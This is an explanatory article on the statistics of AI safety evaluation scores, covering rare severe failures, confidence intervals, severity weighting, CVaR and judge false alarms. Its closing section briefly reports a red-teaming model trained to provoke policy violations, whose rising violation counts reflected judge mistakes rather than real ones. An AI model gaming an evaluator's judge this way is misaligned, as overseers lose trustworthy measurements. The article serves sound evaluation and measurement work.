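# Robust statistics for safety evaluation scores dominated by rare severe failures

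## Harm scores and why their average is hard to estimate

A safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI model does, or could do, when people use it. An evaluator collects outputs from the model, scores each one for harmfulness and summarizes the scores, most often by their average. When nearly all of the outputs are harmless and a handful are very bad, the average depends heavily on how many bad outputs happen to turn up in the test. Robust statistics is the study of estimators that limit the influence of a few extreme observations. Such an estimator varies less than the average, but the observations it discounts can account for most of the harm in a safety evaluation.

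### From prompts to one number

An evaluator sends a set of prompts to the model and records one or more outputs for each. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A judge then gives every output a harm score, which is higher the more harm the output does or would do. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and usually works from a rubric, a written list of what an output must contain to earn each score. Finally, the evaluator averages the scores.

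*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains these mechanics to outside evaluators. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide mostly covers capability tests, but two of its recommendations also apply to harm tests. Evaluators should check an automated judge against human judgments on a representative sample and report results with a standard error or an interval.

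In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a rule-based filter first sorts each response into refusal, empty response or compliance. The judge scores only the compliant responses, giving up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the necessary resources, and how far the content goes beyond what is already public. Refusals and empty responses count as zero, and the average over all queries is the framework's "expected harm". *SHARP* (2026), a framework for social harms, has three language models judge each response without knowing which model wrote it, and puts the severity scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It attributes social harm more to worst-case failures than to average behavior, so it summarizes the scores with statistics that give weight to the worst outputs, a family that includes CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction.

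Averages of this kind often have very narrow margins of error. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the model o3 averaged 2.461 with a standard error of 0.011 and a 95% interval from 2.439 to 2.483. That precision is believable because ratings can differ by at most three points, so no single rating among thousands affects the average much. A single rating can have a much larger effect on a scale where one output can count a thousand times as much as another.

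The evaluator wants to know the expected harm, which is the true average harm per output over the distribution of uses that the evaluation is about. The average of the scores in hand may differ from it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators may not say which they are reporting. An estimate for the wider population needs a sample that resembles it. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), most pre-release evaluations don't meet this need because their coverage is insufficient, their contents are unrepresentative and they are generally recognizable as tests. To address this, OpenAI has started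 to preview a candidate model's behavior on realistic conversation contexts, as described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The average can be badly wrong even if the sample is representative, the outputs are independent of one another and the judge makes no mistakes. Two invented models illustrate how this happens.

### Models A and B

| | Outputs scoring 0 | Outputs scoring 1 | Outputs scoring 1,000 | Expected harm |
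|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.049 |
| Model B | 79.99% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.3 |

The expected harm is each score times its probability, added up:

A: 0.95 × 0 + 0.049 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.049

B: 0.7999 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.3

Model B produces harmful outputs four times as often as model A, but A does three and a half times as much harm. About 95% of A's harm comes from one output in a thousand. A severe failure is an output whose harm score is above a threshold the evaluator set in advance. For these two models, any threshold from 1 to just under 1,000 selects only the outputs that score 1,000.

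The evaluator tests each model on 2,000 independent outputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that direct sampling of this kind yields, on average, N × p cases of a behavior with probability p in N samples. Model A therefore averages two severe failures per test and model B averages 0.2, so most tests of B will contain none.

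The rates in the example are invented, but real models do have harmful outputs that a small sample misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, with no attempt to trick them. When the researchers took one output per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The judge gave scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted everything from 0.75 up as harmful, so the result shows how rare harmful outputs can be but not how much they differ in severity. The experiment also used only harmful requests, unlike ordinary use. Even though severe failures are rare, a model like A would produce about a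 thousand of them a day if it produced a million outputs a day.

### Variance, standard error and heavy tails

The sample mean is the average of the 2,000 observed harm scores. It is unbiased, so over many repetitions of the test, the sample means for A average 1.049. The sample mean from a single test can be far from 1.049, and how far depends on the spread of the individual scores.

Variance measures the spread. Take the distance of each possible score from the expected harm, square it, and average the squares according to their probabilities. For A, writing σ² for the variance:

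σ² = 0.95 × (0 − 1.049)² + 0.049 × (1 − 1.049)² + 0.001 × (1,000 − 1.049)² ≈ 999

The last term, for severe failures, makes up 99.9% of the total. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the harm score. For A it is about 31.6.

The average of many outputs varies less than a single output does. With n independent outputs the standard deviation of the sample mean, known as the standard error, is σ divided by √n:

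31.6 / √2,000 = 31.6 / 44.7 ≈ 0.71

So the typical error of the estimate is about two-thirds of the expected harm itself. For B, the standard deviation is 10.0 and the standard error is 0.22, which is three-quarters of B's expected harm. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values more often than an exponential distribution, in which high values become rarer by a constant factor with each equal increase. An exponential distribution with the same mean as A would produce a score of 1,000 or more about once in 10^414 outputs, while A produces one in every thousand. Formally, the term describes what happens as scores grow without limit, so neither A nor B is heavy-tailed, because their scores stop at 1,000. At 2,000 outputs, this distinction makes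 little difference to the sample mean, since nearly all the variance comes from outputs that the test may not contain.

### The usual 95% interval on Model A

A real evaluator sees only the 2,000 scores and knows neither σ nor the expected harm. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, defines it as a pair of limits, computed from the data, that enclose the true mean with a stated probability, usually 95%. This probability describes the procedure rather than any one interval, so if many evaluators repeated the test and each computed an interval, 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. Delta (δ) is the allowed probability that an interval misses the true mean, here 0.05.

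For an average, the standard recipe is

sample mean ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which keeps 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. NIST gives the same standard error, s / √n, for the simple average of a benchmark.

On A, the sample mean depends almost entirely on how many severe failures the sample contains. About 98 of the 2,000 outputs score 1, and together they add roughly 98 / 2,000 = 0.049 to the mean. This amount varies little from test to test. Each severe failure scores 1,000 and adds 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5, so a sample with K severe failures has a mean close to 0.049 + 0.5 × K.

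Each output has a 0.999 chance of not being a severe failure, so the chance that a sample of 2,000 contains no severe failures is 0.999 to the power 2,000, or 13.5%. In that case the sample contains about 98 ones and 1,902 zeros. Its mean is 0.049 and its standard deviation s is √(0.049 × 0.951) ≈ 0.216. The standard error is therefore 0.0048, and the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.06, far below the true mean of 1.049.

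The same arithmetic for the other values of K gives the full picture:

| Severe failures in the sample | Probability | Sample mean | 95% interval | Contains 1.049? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | No, too low |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.55 | −0.43 to 1.53 | Yes |
| 2 | 27.1% | 1.05 | −0.34 to 2.43 | Yes |
| 3 | 18.1% | 1.55 | −0.15 to 3.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 9.0% | 2.05 | 0.09 to 4.01 | Yes |
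| 5 to 7 | 5.1% | 2.55 to 3.55 | lower limit 0.36 to 0.96 | Yes |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 4.05 or more | lower limit 1.28 or more | No, too high |

The rows marked "Yes" add up to about 86%. The interval should fail once in 20 tests, but it fails more than once in eight. In over 99% of these failures the interval is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. Several of the intervals also extend below zero, although no harm score is negative.

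Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that when a sample from a skewed distribution happens to lack the large values, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation s are both too small, so the interval is too low and too narrow. To protect against this, a correct interval has to extend many standard errors toward the long tail. In the worst row of the table, it would have to extend more than 200 standard errors to reach 1.049. Hesterberg adds that most people, on seeing a few large values, would intuitively discount them and extend the interval the other way.

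### Why 2,000 outputs are too few

The recipe rests on the central limit theorem. For n independent draws from any distribution with a finite variance, the theorem states that the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, divided by σ / √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as n grows. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, stress that the theorem describes only the limit. It does not bound the error at 2,000 outputs or at any other fixed sample size.

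With 2,000 outputs, the sample mean of A is far from normally distributed. Its values cluster around 0.05, 0.55, 1.05, 1.55 and so on, with almost nothing in between. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard error would put about 7% of the estimates below zero, even though the sample mean can't be negative.

The required n depends on how lopsided the scores are. Owen notes that a very common rule of thumb accepts 30 observations, and that there is no sharp line at which a sample becomes large enough. A more careful rule uses the skewness, which is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by σ³. Symmetric distributions have a skewness of 0, the exponential distribution has 2, and A has about 31.6 (which equals its standard deviation only by coincidence). Owen cites Boos and Hughes-Oliver, who ran simulations and suggested using at least (5.66 × skewness)² observations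 for a nominal 95% interval to cover the truth at least 94% of the time. A would need about 32,000 outputs, 16 times the size of the test, and B, with a skewness near 100, would need about 319,000. For some real electronic commerce data, the same rule required at least 114,000 observations.

Hesterberg's stricter standard requires the interval to miss on each side at a rate within 10% of the intended 2.5%. Even the mildly skewed exponential distribution then needs about 5,000 observations. Since the error is roughly proportional to skewness / √n, A would need about 1.2 million.

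Somewhat larger tests barely improve coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) reports simulations of an event with a probability of one in a million, in samples large enough to contain five such events on average. The standard 95% interval contained the true probability about 87% of the time. For A, an average of five severe failures corresponds to 5,000 outputs, so testing two and a half times as many outputs would leave the coverage almost unchanged. A sample of that size is very unlikely to contain no severe failures, but samples with one or two now give intervals that end below the true value.

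No formula can solve the problem from the data alone. Owen recalls a theorem that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 for very broad classes of distributions, in which the mean can take any value and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a procedure's result is guaranteed to include the true mean with probability 1 − δ, it also includes every other number with at least that probability, which makes it useless. This happens because any 2,000 outputs are compatible with the existence of a still more harmful output that was too rare to appear but would shift the expected harm by any amount. A known maximum score rules out such outputs and makes guaranteed intervals possible, though they are wider.

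### Chebyshev's bound

There is a statement about the sample mean that holds at every sample size, for an evaluator who knows σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lies at least a distance t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². The variance of the sample mean is σ² / n. Setting σ² / (n × t²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean misses the expected harm by no more than

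σ / √(n × δ)

For A, with 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, the bound is 31.6 / √100 = 3.16, which allows an error of three times the expected harm. The normal approximation gives 1.96 × 0.71 ≈ 1.39.

For A, the bound is much looser than necessary. The sample mean misses by more than 3.16 only if the sample contains nine or more severe failures, which happens about once in 4,000 tests. But the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same variance, and some come very close to it. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) constructs one. With A's variance, 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, this distribution's sample mean misses by at least 2.95 in at least 5% of tests, compared with the guaranteed limit of 3.16. The distribution nearly always takes the value 0, but about once in 35,000 draws it takes a value of about 5,900, positive or negative. Between 5% and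 6% of tests contain one of these values, and a single one moves the average by 2.95. The worst case for the sample mean is therefore a rarer and more extreme version of a severe failure. Lugosi and Mendelson conclude that Chebyshev's bound is essentially the best available for the sample mean when only a finite variance is assumed.

Because of that generality, the margin from Chebyshev's bound grows much faster than the normal approximation's as the required confidence rises. If the evaluator wants to be wrong once in 1,000 tests instead of once in 20, the margin for A widens from 1.39 to 2.33 under the normal approximation and from 3.16 to 22.3 under Chebyshev's bound. Robust estimators such as median-of-means and Catoni's own were designed to close this gap. The sample mean's weakness is its occasional large errors rather than its average squared error, since Catoni notes that no estimator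 has a better worst case by that second measure.

Chebyshev's formula also requires σ, which is hard to know. If an evaluator's sample of A contains no severe failure and they use the observed s of 0.216 in place of σ, the margin is 0.022 and the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. Like the usual interval, it does not contain the true value.

### Which model looks worse

Evaluators often need a ranking more than an exact figure, and the sample mean is better for ranking than for estimating the exact figure. B's sample mean is close to 0.2 + 0.5 × K, where K is now the number of severe failures in B's sample. If both samples contain the same number of severe failures, B's mean is about 0.15 higher because of its many minor harms. If A's sample contains one more than B's, A's mean is about 0.35 higher. A therefore ranks as worse exactly when its sample contains more severe failures than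 B's.

B's sample contains none with probability 0.819, one with probability 0.164 and two with probability 0.016. The chances that A's sample contains more than none, more than one and more than two are 0.865, 0.594 and 0.323. Multiplying and adding gives

0.819 × 0.865 + 0.164 × 0.594 + 0.016 × 0.323 ≈ 0.81

The sample mean thus ranks the two models correctly in about 81% of tests, which is modest given that their expected harms differ by a factor of three and a half and each test uses 2,000 outputs per model. Angell and colleagues found this kind of reversal in an experiment with real models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of outputs per request reached about 1,000, and to more requests after that. At 10,000 outputs per request, Llama gave harmful answers to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

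In 11% of tests, neither sample contains a severe failure, and these tests produce more than half of the wrong rankings of A and B. The evaluator then estimates A's expected harm at 0.05, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.06, and B's at 0.20, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.22. Neither interval contains the system's true expected harm. B's interval excludes it whenever B's sample contains no severe failure, so the nominal 95% interval covers B's expected harm only about 18% of the time. Because the two intervals do not overlap, the evaluator would confidently report that A is four times safer than B.

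## Choosing a severity scale and the quantity to estimate

Model A's expected harm is three and a half times model B's only because one severe failure counts as much as 1,000 minor harms. Few rubrics include such a ratio. A typical rubric sorts outputs into levels, for example from 0 for harmless to 4 for catastrophic. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks outputs by harm but doesn't define how much worse one level is than another. An evaluator who averages the level numbers assumes that every step adds the same amount of harm.

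Averaging severity levels treats each step between levels as equally large, which is often hard to believe. On the seven-level scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), level 1 means essentially no harm, level 2 a small financial loss or a brief inconvenience, level 6 serious injury or bankruptcy, and level 7 death or permanent disability. In a plain average of these numbers, going from serious injury to death adds as much as going from no harm to a brief inconvenience.

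### How weights change a ranking

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 outputs from each of two more invented models, C and D, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the number of outputs at each level and the average under two sets of weights.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average with weights 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average with weights 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
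| Model C | 90 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 12.25 |
| Model D | 60 | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0.58 | 4.45 |

With equal steps, C averages (5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 100 = 0.19, and D looks three times as harmful. With the second set of weights, C averages (5 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 100 + 1 × 1,000) / 100 = 12.25 and looks almost three times as harmful as D. The order changes when each level above 1 counts about 4.4 times as much as the level below it, so an evaluator needs to know whether the true ratio is above or below 4.4 to say which model is worse. The order of A and B also reverses if their severe failures score 4 instead of 1,000, which makes A's expected harm 0.053 and B's 0.2004.

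*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced quantities produces systematic inversions that more data cannot fix. It instead proposes the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the spacing of the levels from the ratings and adjusts for strict and lenient judges. That spacing reflects how hard it is to move a rating from one level to the next, but the ratings contain no information about how much more harm a level-4 output does than one at a lower level.

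Multiplying levels raises the same problem. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, multiplies a question's hazard level, from 1 to 5, by a factor between 1/4 and 1 that reflects how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. An answer with the lowest factor scores 1.25 on a level-5 question, and an answer with the highest factor scores 2 on a level-2 question. This order depends on treating 5 and 2 as quantities, although they were originally ranks.

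The numbers on the scale may matter less than this suggests. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used a judge model to score the responses of eight models on several number ranges, then converted the scores to a common scale of 0 to 100. On one benchmark, the average score was up to 9.8 points lower than with a five-point scale, yet the ranking of the eight models never changed. However, the benchmarks tested capabilities rather than harm, and the experiment didn't try weights that differ a thousandfold.

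### Who sets the weights

Most safety benchmarks do not grade severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The paper recommends that designers state whether their levels represent equal steps, powers or catastrophic thresholds.

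Even when experts rate the severity of harms, the weights for each level may be chosen another way. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions in medical consultations. They weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, after searching a grid for the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. A stable ranking is useful, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. When combining the ratings, the study counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise dropped it one tier, so a single dissent could cut its weight from 24 to 8. This rule reduces the effect of noisy severe ratings but also discounts some genuine ones.

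Other evaluators ask language models to rate severity. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, averages two models' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The two models ordered the hazards very similarly (rank correlation 0.94), and human rankings agreed with the assigned levels in 93.3% of the 30 pairs checked. These checks test only the order of the hazards, not whether a hazard rated 8 is twice as bad as one rated 4.

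A more demanding approach is to express harm in a unit that exists outside the benchmark, such as money. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues convert failure rates into expected monetary losses, using the prevalence of the relevant requests and data on the size of losses. They estimate a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Using money gives the steps on the severity scale a definite meaning, although someone still has to assign a monetary value to an injury or a death.

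An evaluator can also report how responses are distributed over severity levels and let readers apply any weights they choose. OpenAI did this in part in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which reports the distribution over four levels, from negligible to high, based on both severity and the likelihood of real-world harm. With the paper's new training method, high-severity responses to malicious prompts became rarer and low-severity ones more common.

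### What a cap does

Any scale with a top score caps severity, and the cap determines how much weight the worst failures get. If the scale for A and B stopped at 100 instead of 1,000, A's expected harm would be 0.149 and B's 0.21, so B would rank as worse. The ranking changes at a cap of about 168. Lowering the cap to 100 also makes the estimate more precise, but the quantity being estimated then leaves out most of the harm. With 2,000 outputs, A's standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.07.

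In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, GPT-4o scores the severity of each request from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm scores 1 to 3, and lethal or catastrophic harm scores 7 to 10. A catastrophe therefore counts at most ten times as much as the smallest harm, and a mass-casualty attack counts at most about 1.4 times as much as the mildest lethal case.

A maximum score of 1 hides differences in severity when moderately bad outputs already score close to it. The maximum is harmless in itself, since dividing all of A's and B's scores by 1,000 would preserve every ratio. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models, in categories ranging from spam to chemical and biological weapons. Half of a model's harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives scores from 0 to 1. The other half is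 a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini picks the model's output as more harmful than another model's. The win rate is the same whether a model's outputs are always slightly worse or always a thousand times worse. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams, so no model's score on weapons can be more than 10% higher than that.

The two halves of the score correlate at only 0.41, so the choice of scorer matters as well. HarmProfile also contains only harmful outputs, which the researchers elicited by having models prepare test cases for safety classifiers. It can therefore help estimate how severe failures are, but not how often they occur in ordinary use, and expected harm depends on both. Scores on a bounded scale also cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, as *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) notes of its own severity grid.

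### Five quantities an evaluator could estimate

After fixing the scale, the evaluator must choose which feature of the score distribution to estimate. In the table, X is the harm score of a randomly chosen output, E is the average over the distribution of uses, P is probability, and t is the severe-failure threshold.

| Quantity | Formula | Model A | Model B | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
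| Expected harm | E[X] | 1.049 | 0.3 | Comparing the total harm of two models, or weighing harm against benefit |
| Rate of severe failures | P(X > t) | 0.1% | 0.01% | Holding a model to a fixed limit, or preparing for incidents |
| 95% quantile | smallest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.95 | 0 | 1 | Stating a level that at least 95% of outputs do not exceed |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | average of all quantiles from 95% to 100% | 20.98 | 3.00 | Limiting how bad the worst outputs are on average |
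| Largest observed score | max(X₁, …, Xₙ) | 1,000 in 86% of tests | 1,000 in 18% of tests | Finding failures to investigate and fix |

B is worse by the 95% quantile, because that measure doesn't depend on how high the worst 5% of scores are. A's 95% quantile would still be 0 if its severe failures scored a billion. The 99.9% quantile is 1 for both models, and A's quantile jumps to 1,000 only above that level.

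The largest observed score has a different defect because it depends on the number of outputs tested. Both models can produce a score of 1,000, so the true maximum doesn't distinguish them. B's largest score would be 1,000 in 86% of tests with 20,000 outputs, the same percentage as for A with 2,000. A single score of 1,000 still proves that the failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to start fixing it.

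### CVaR on models A and B

CVaR goes further than a quantile by averaging the scores beyond the cutoff. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) gives the definition as an integral over quantiles, where VaR (value-at-risk) at level u is the u-quantile. For the worst 5% it reads

CVaR = (1 / 0.05) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0.95 to 1

A's worst 5% of outputs consist of the 0.1% that score 1,000 and the 4.9% that score 1. B's consist of the 0.01% that score 1,000 and another 4.99% that score 1:

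A: (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 = 20.98

B: (0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.0499 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ 3.00

Another common formula averages all scores at or above the 95% quantile. It agrees with the integral when few outputs share the score at the cutoff, but in harm tests a large share of outputs may score exactly 0. A's 95% quantile is 0, so this formula averages all of A's outputs and returns the expected harm, 1.049. For B, it averages the 20.01% of outputs that score 1 or more and returns 1.50, which reverses the ranking. An evaluator with many tied scores should therefore use the integral. Which end of the scale to average depends on whether high or low scores are bad. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR to train models on rewards, where low values are bad, so its worst fraction is the lowest.

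To estimate CVaR from a test of 2,000 outputs, the evaluator sorts the scores and averages the top 100. In 13.5% of tests, A's sample contains no severe failure. The top 100 scores are then about 98 ones and two zeros, so the estimate is about 1, while the true value is about 21. Each severe failure in the sample adds roughly 10 to the estimate. Since all of A's harm lies in its worst 5% of outputs, its CVaR is 20 times its expected harm, and the estimate has about the same relative error as the sample mean.

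CVaR does help somewhat in the 11% of tests in which neither sample contains a severe failure. In those tests, the sample mean makes A look four times safer than B, whereas the CVaR estimate is about 1 for both. CVaR removes the false difference by ignoring most of B's minor harms, but the evaluator still can't tell that A is worse.

### Tail measures on real models

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied to language models a method from economics and finance for comparing whole distributions. When higher scores mean more harm, one model is worse by first-order stochastic dominance if its scores are at least as high as the other's at every quantile. Everyone who regards higher scores as worse will then rank the two models the same way, whatever weights they give the levels. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because D has more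 outputs at level 1 or above (40 against 10) but C has more at level 4 (1 against 0), which is why changing the weights could reverse their order.

Second-order dominance requires only that the worse model's CVaR be at least as high as the other's for every worst fraction of outputs, from the most extreme outputs to the whole distribution. Every evaluator for whom each additional point of harm matters at least as much as the one before will then agree on the ranking. Model A is worse than model B in this sense. An evaluator could rank B as worse only by counting a severe failure for less than its score, as the equal-step scale and the cap of 100 both do.

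A finite sample can't confirm dominance at every quantile, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how far each pair of models departs from it. They scored about 200,000 text completions from each of five openly available models for toxicity. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed, with MPT 30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. In a separate comparison of how well twelve models follow instructions, Flan-T5 ranked near last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses.

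*SHARP* made CVaR its main measure and applied it to eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. It converts its judges' ratings from 1 to 10 into evenly spaced values and combines these into four scores, h₁ to h₄, for bias, unfairness, ethical misalignment and factual unreliability. Two further formulas merge the four:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −ln(1 − H)

(A tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps L finite.) H is high if any one of the four scores is high, and its values cluster near 1. The CVaR of H for the worst 5% of prompts exceeds 0.96 for ten of the eleven models and is 0.998 for both Llama models. L, which SHARP calls log-risk, spreads these values out: an H of 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale, the two Llama models score 7.93 and 8.40. But the logarithm also imposes a weighting, because halving H's distance from 1 always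 adds 0.69 to L, regardless of how much additional harm that represents.

SHARP gives 95% intervals, computed by redrawing the prompts at random 10,000 times. Six of the eleven models show the pattern:

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk, worst 5% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
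| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The interval for the difference in CVaR excludes zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. SHARP's abstract adds that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility. Its CVaR results don't support this for the tail, because models whose CVaRs differ more than twofold have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Ranking the eleven models by mean and by CVaR gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose CVaRs are 8% apart, swap places. SHARP presents the order of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as dependent on the measure, but gpt-oss-120b has both the lower mean and the lower CVaR, and the interval for the difference in CVaR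 runs from −0.23 to 1.25.

So for these models the tail measure adds little to the mean, but that may not hold for rarer failures. Each model answered each prompt once, so the worst 5% consists of about 45 responses. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses would be absent from about 41% of tests of this size.

### Expected harm or a tail measure

The main argument for expected harm is that it can be summed across outputs and averaged across uses. A million outputs from A cause about 1,049,000 units of harm and a million from B about 300,000, and an evaluator can compare these totals with each model's benefits. If people use a model partly for chat and partly for coding, its overall expected harm is the weighted average of its expected harm in each use, whereas CVaR has to be recomputed from the pooled outputs. CVaR also ignores harm outside the chosen fraction. Half of B's total harm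 falls outside it, so a developer could eliminate three-quarters of B's minor harms without improving its CVaR.

Defenders of tail measures reply that expected harm treats 1,000 brief inconveniences as equivalent to one severe failure, and many people would reject that equivalence if the failure is a death. Angell and colleagues call for evaluations to account for tail risks, since even rare harmful outputs occur at the scale of deployment. Expected harm includes those outputs, but a single average can't show whether the harm comes from many small failures or a few disasters. A developer or regulator who wants to keep disasters below a fixed number needs to know how often they occur.

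A more basic objection to the weights is that they are value judgments. Doubling the score of A's severe failures would nearly double its expected harm. SHARP describes its coefficients as "stakeholder risk preferences" and invites others to change them. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to state whose values define harm. They treat systematic disagreement between demographic groups over harm ratings as information about whose values a scale favors, rather than as noise.

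The objection is correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. Spacing severity levels equally also assigns them weights, a pass-fail rate gives every failure the same weight, and the 5% in CVaR is a choice too. The rate of severe failures requires the fewest such judgments, because it needs only a threshold.

An evaluator who can defend a set of weights should therefore estimate both expected harm and the rate of severe failures, and state the ratio at which the ranking would change. Wu and colleagues similarly report a weighted score and the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which ranges from 2.9% to 24.6% depending on the model. CVaR is worth adding when the decision concerns a limit on the worst outputs, although, like expected harm, it depends on the scores that robust estimators discount.

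## Checking the extreme scores before averaging them

In a test of 2,000 outputs, a single score of 1,000 adds 0.5 to the average, whether or not the judge was right to give it. No estimator can distinguish a mistaken score of 1,000 from a correct one. Trimming drops the highest scores, so it removes both. To find the mistakes, the evaluator has to read the outputs that received the extreme scores.

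### Why most severe flags can be false

Suppose that one output in 1,000 is a severe failure, as with model A. The judge flags 90% of severe failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other outputs (its false-alarm rate). On average, 1,000 outputs divide like this:

| | Severe failures | Other outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as severe | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 994.0 | 994.1 |

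The judge is right about 99.5% of the outputs, but only 15% of its severe flags are real. If each flagged output scores 1,000, the average harm score is about 5.9 for A and 5.3 for B, while their expected harms are 1.049 and 0.3. The false flags add about 5 to both averages, which makes the models look much more alike. With 2,000 outputs per model, A ranks as worse in only about 59% of tests, compared with 81% with an error-free judge.

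*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent re-arrest, calculates how selective a flag must be. If 1% of cases are real, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as any other case for half of its flags to be right. The required ratio is (1 − p) / p, where p is the true rate, so it is 999 for model A and 9,999 for model B. The judge in the example has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.005 = 180. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.09% for half of its flags on model A to be right.

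Pinterest faced the same problem when it began using language models to estimate how often its users see content that violates its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore minimize false alarms when tuning the labeling prompt and only require sensitivity to stay above a set level.

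Some judges do far worse than the one in the example. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents comply with policies when they use tools, compared a language-model judge with human annotators on 207 cases. The humans found 42 violations. The judge flagged 38 of those, but also 121 of the 165 compliant cases. With those error rates and one violation per 1,000 cases, about one flag in 800 would be a real violation.

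Searching for failures can make this worse, because a search guided by a judge's scores also finds the judge's mistakes. PROBE trained a model to provoke violations in other agents. During one training run, the judge's count of one type of violation rose from 133 to 302, but a rule-based check confirmed none of them.

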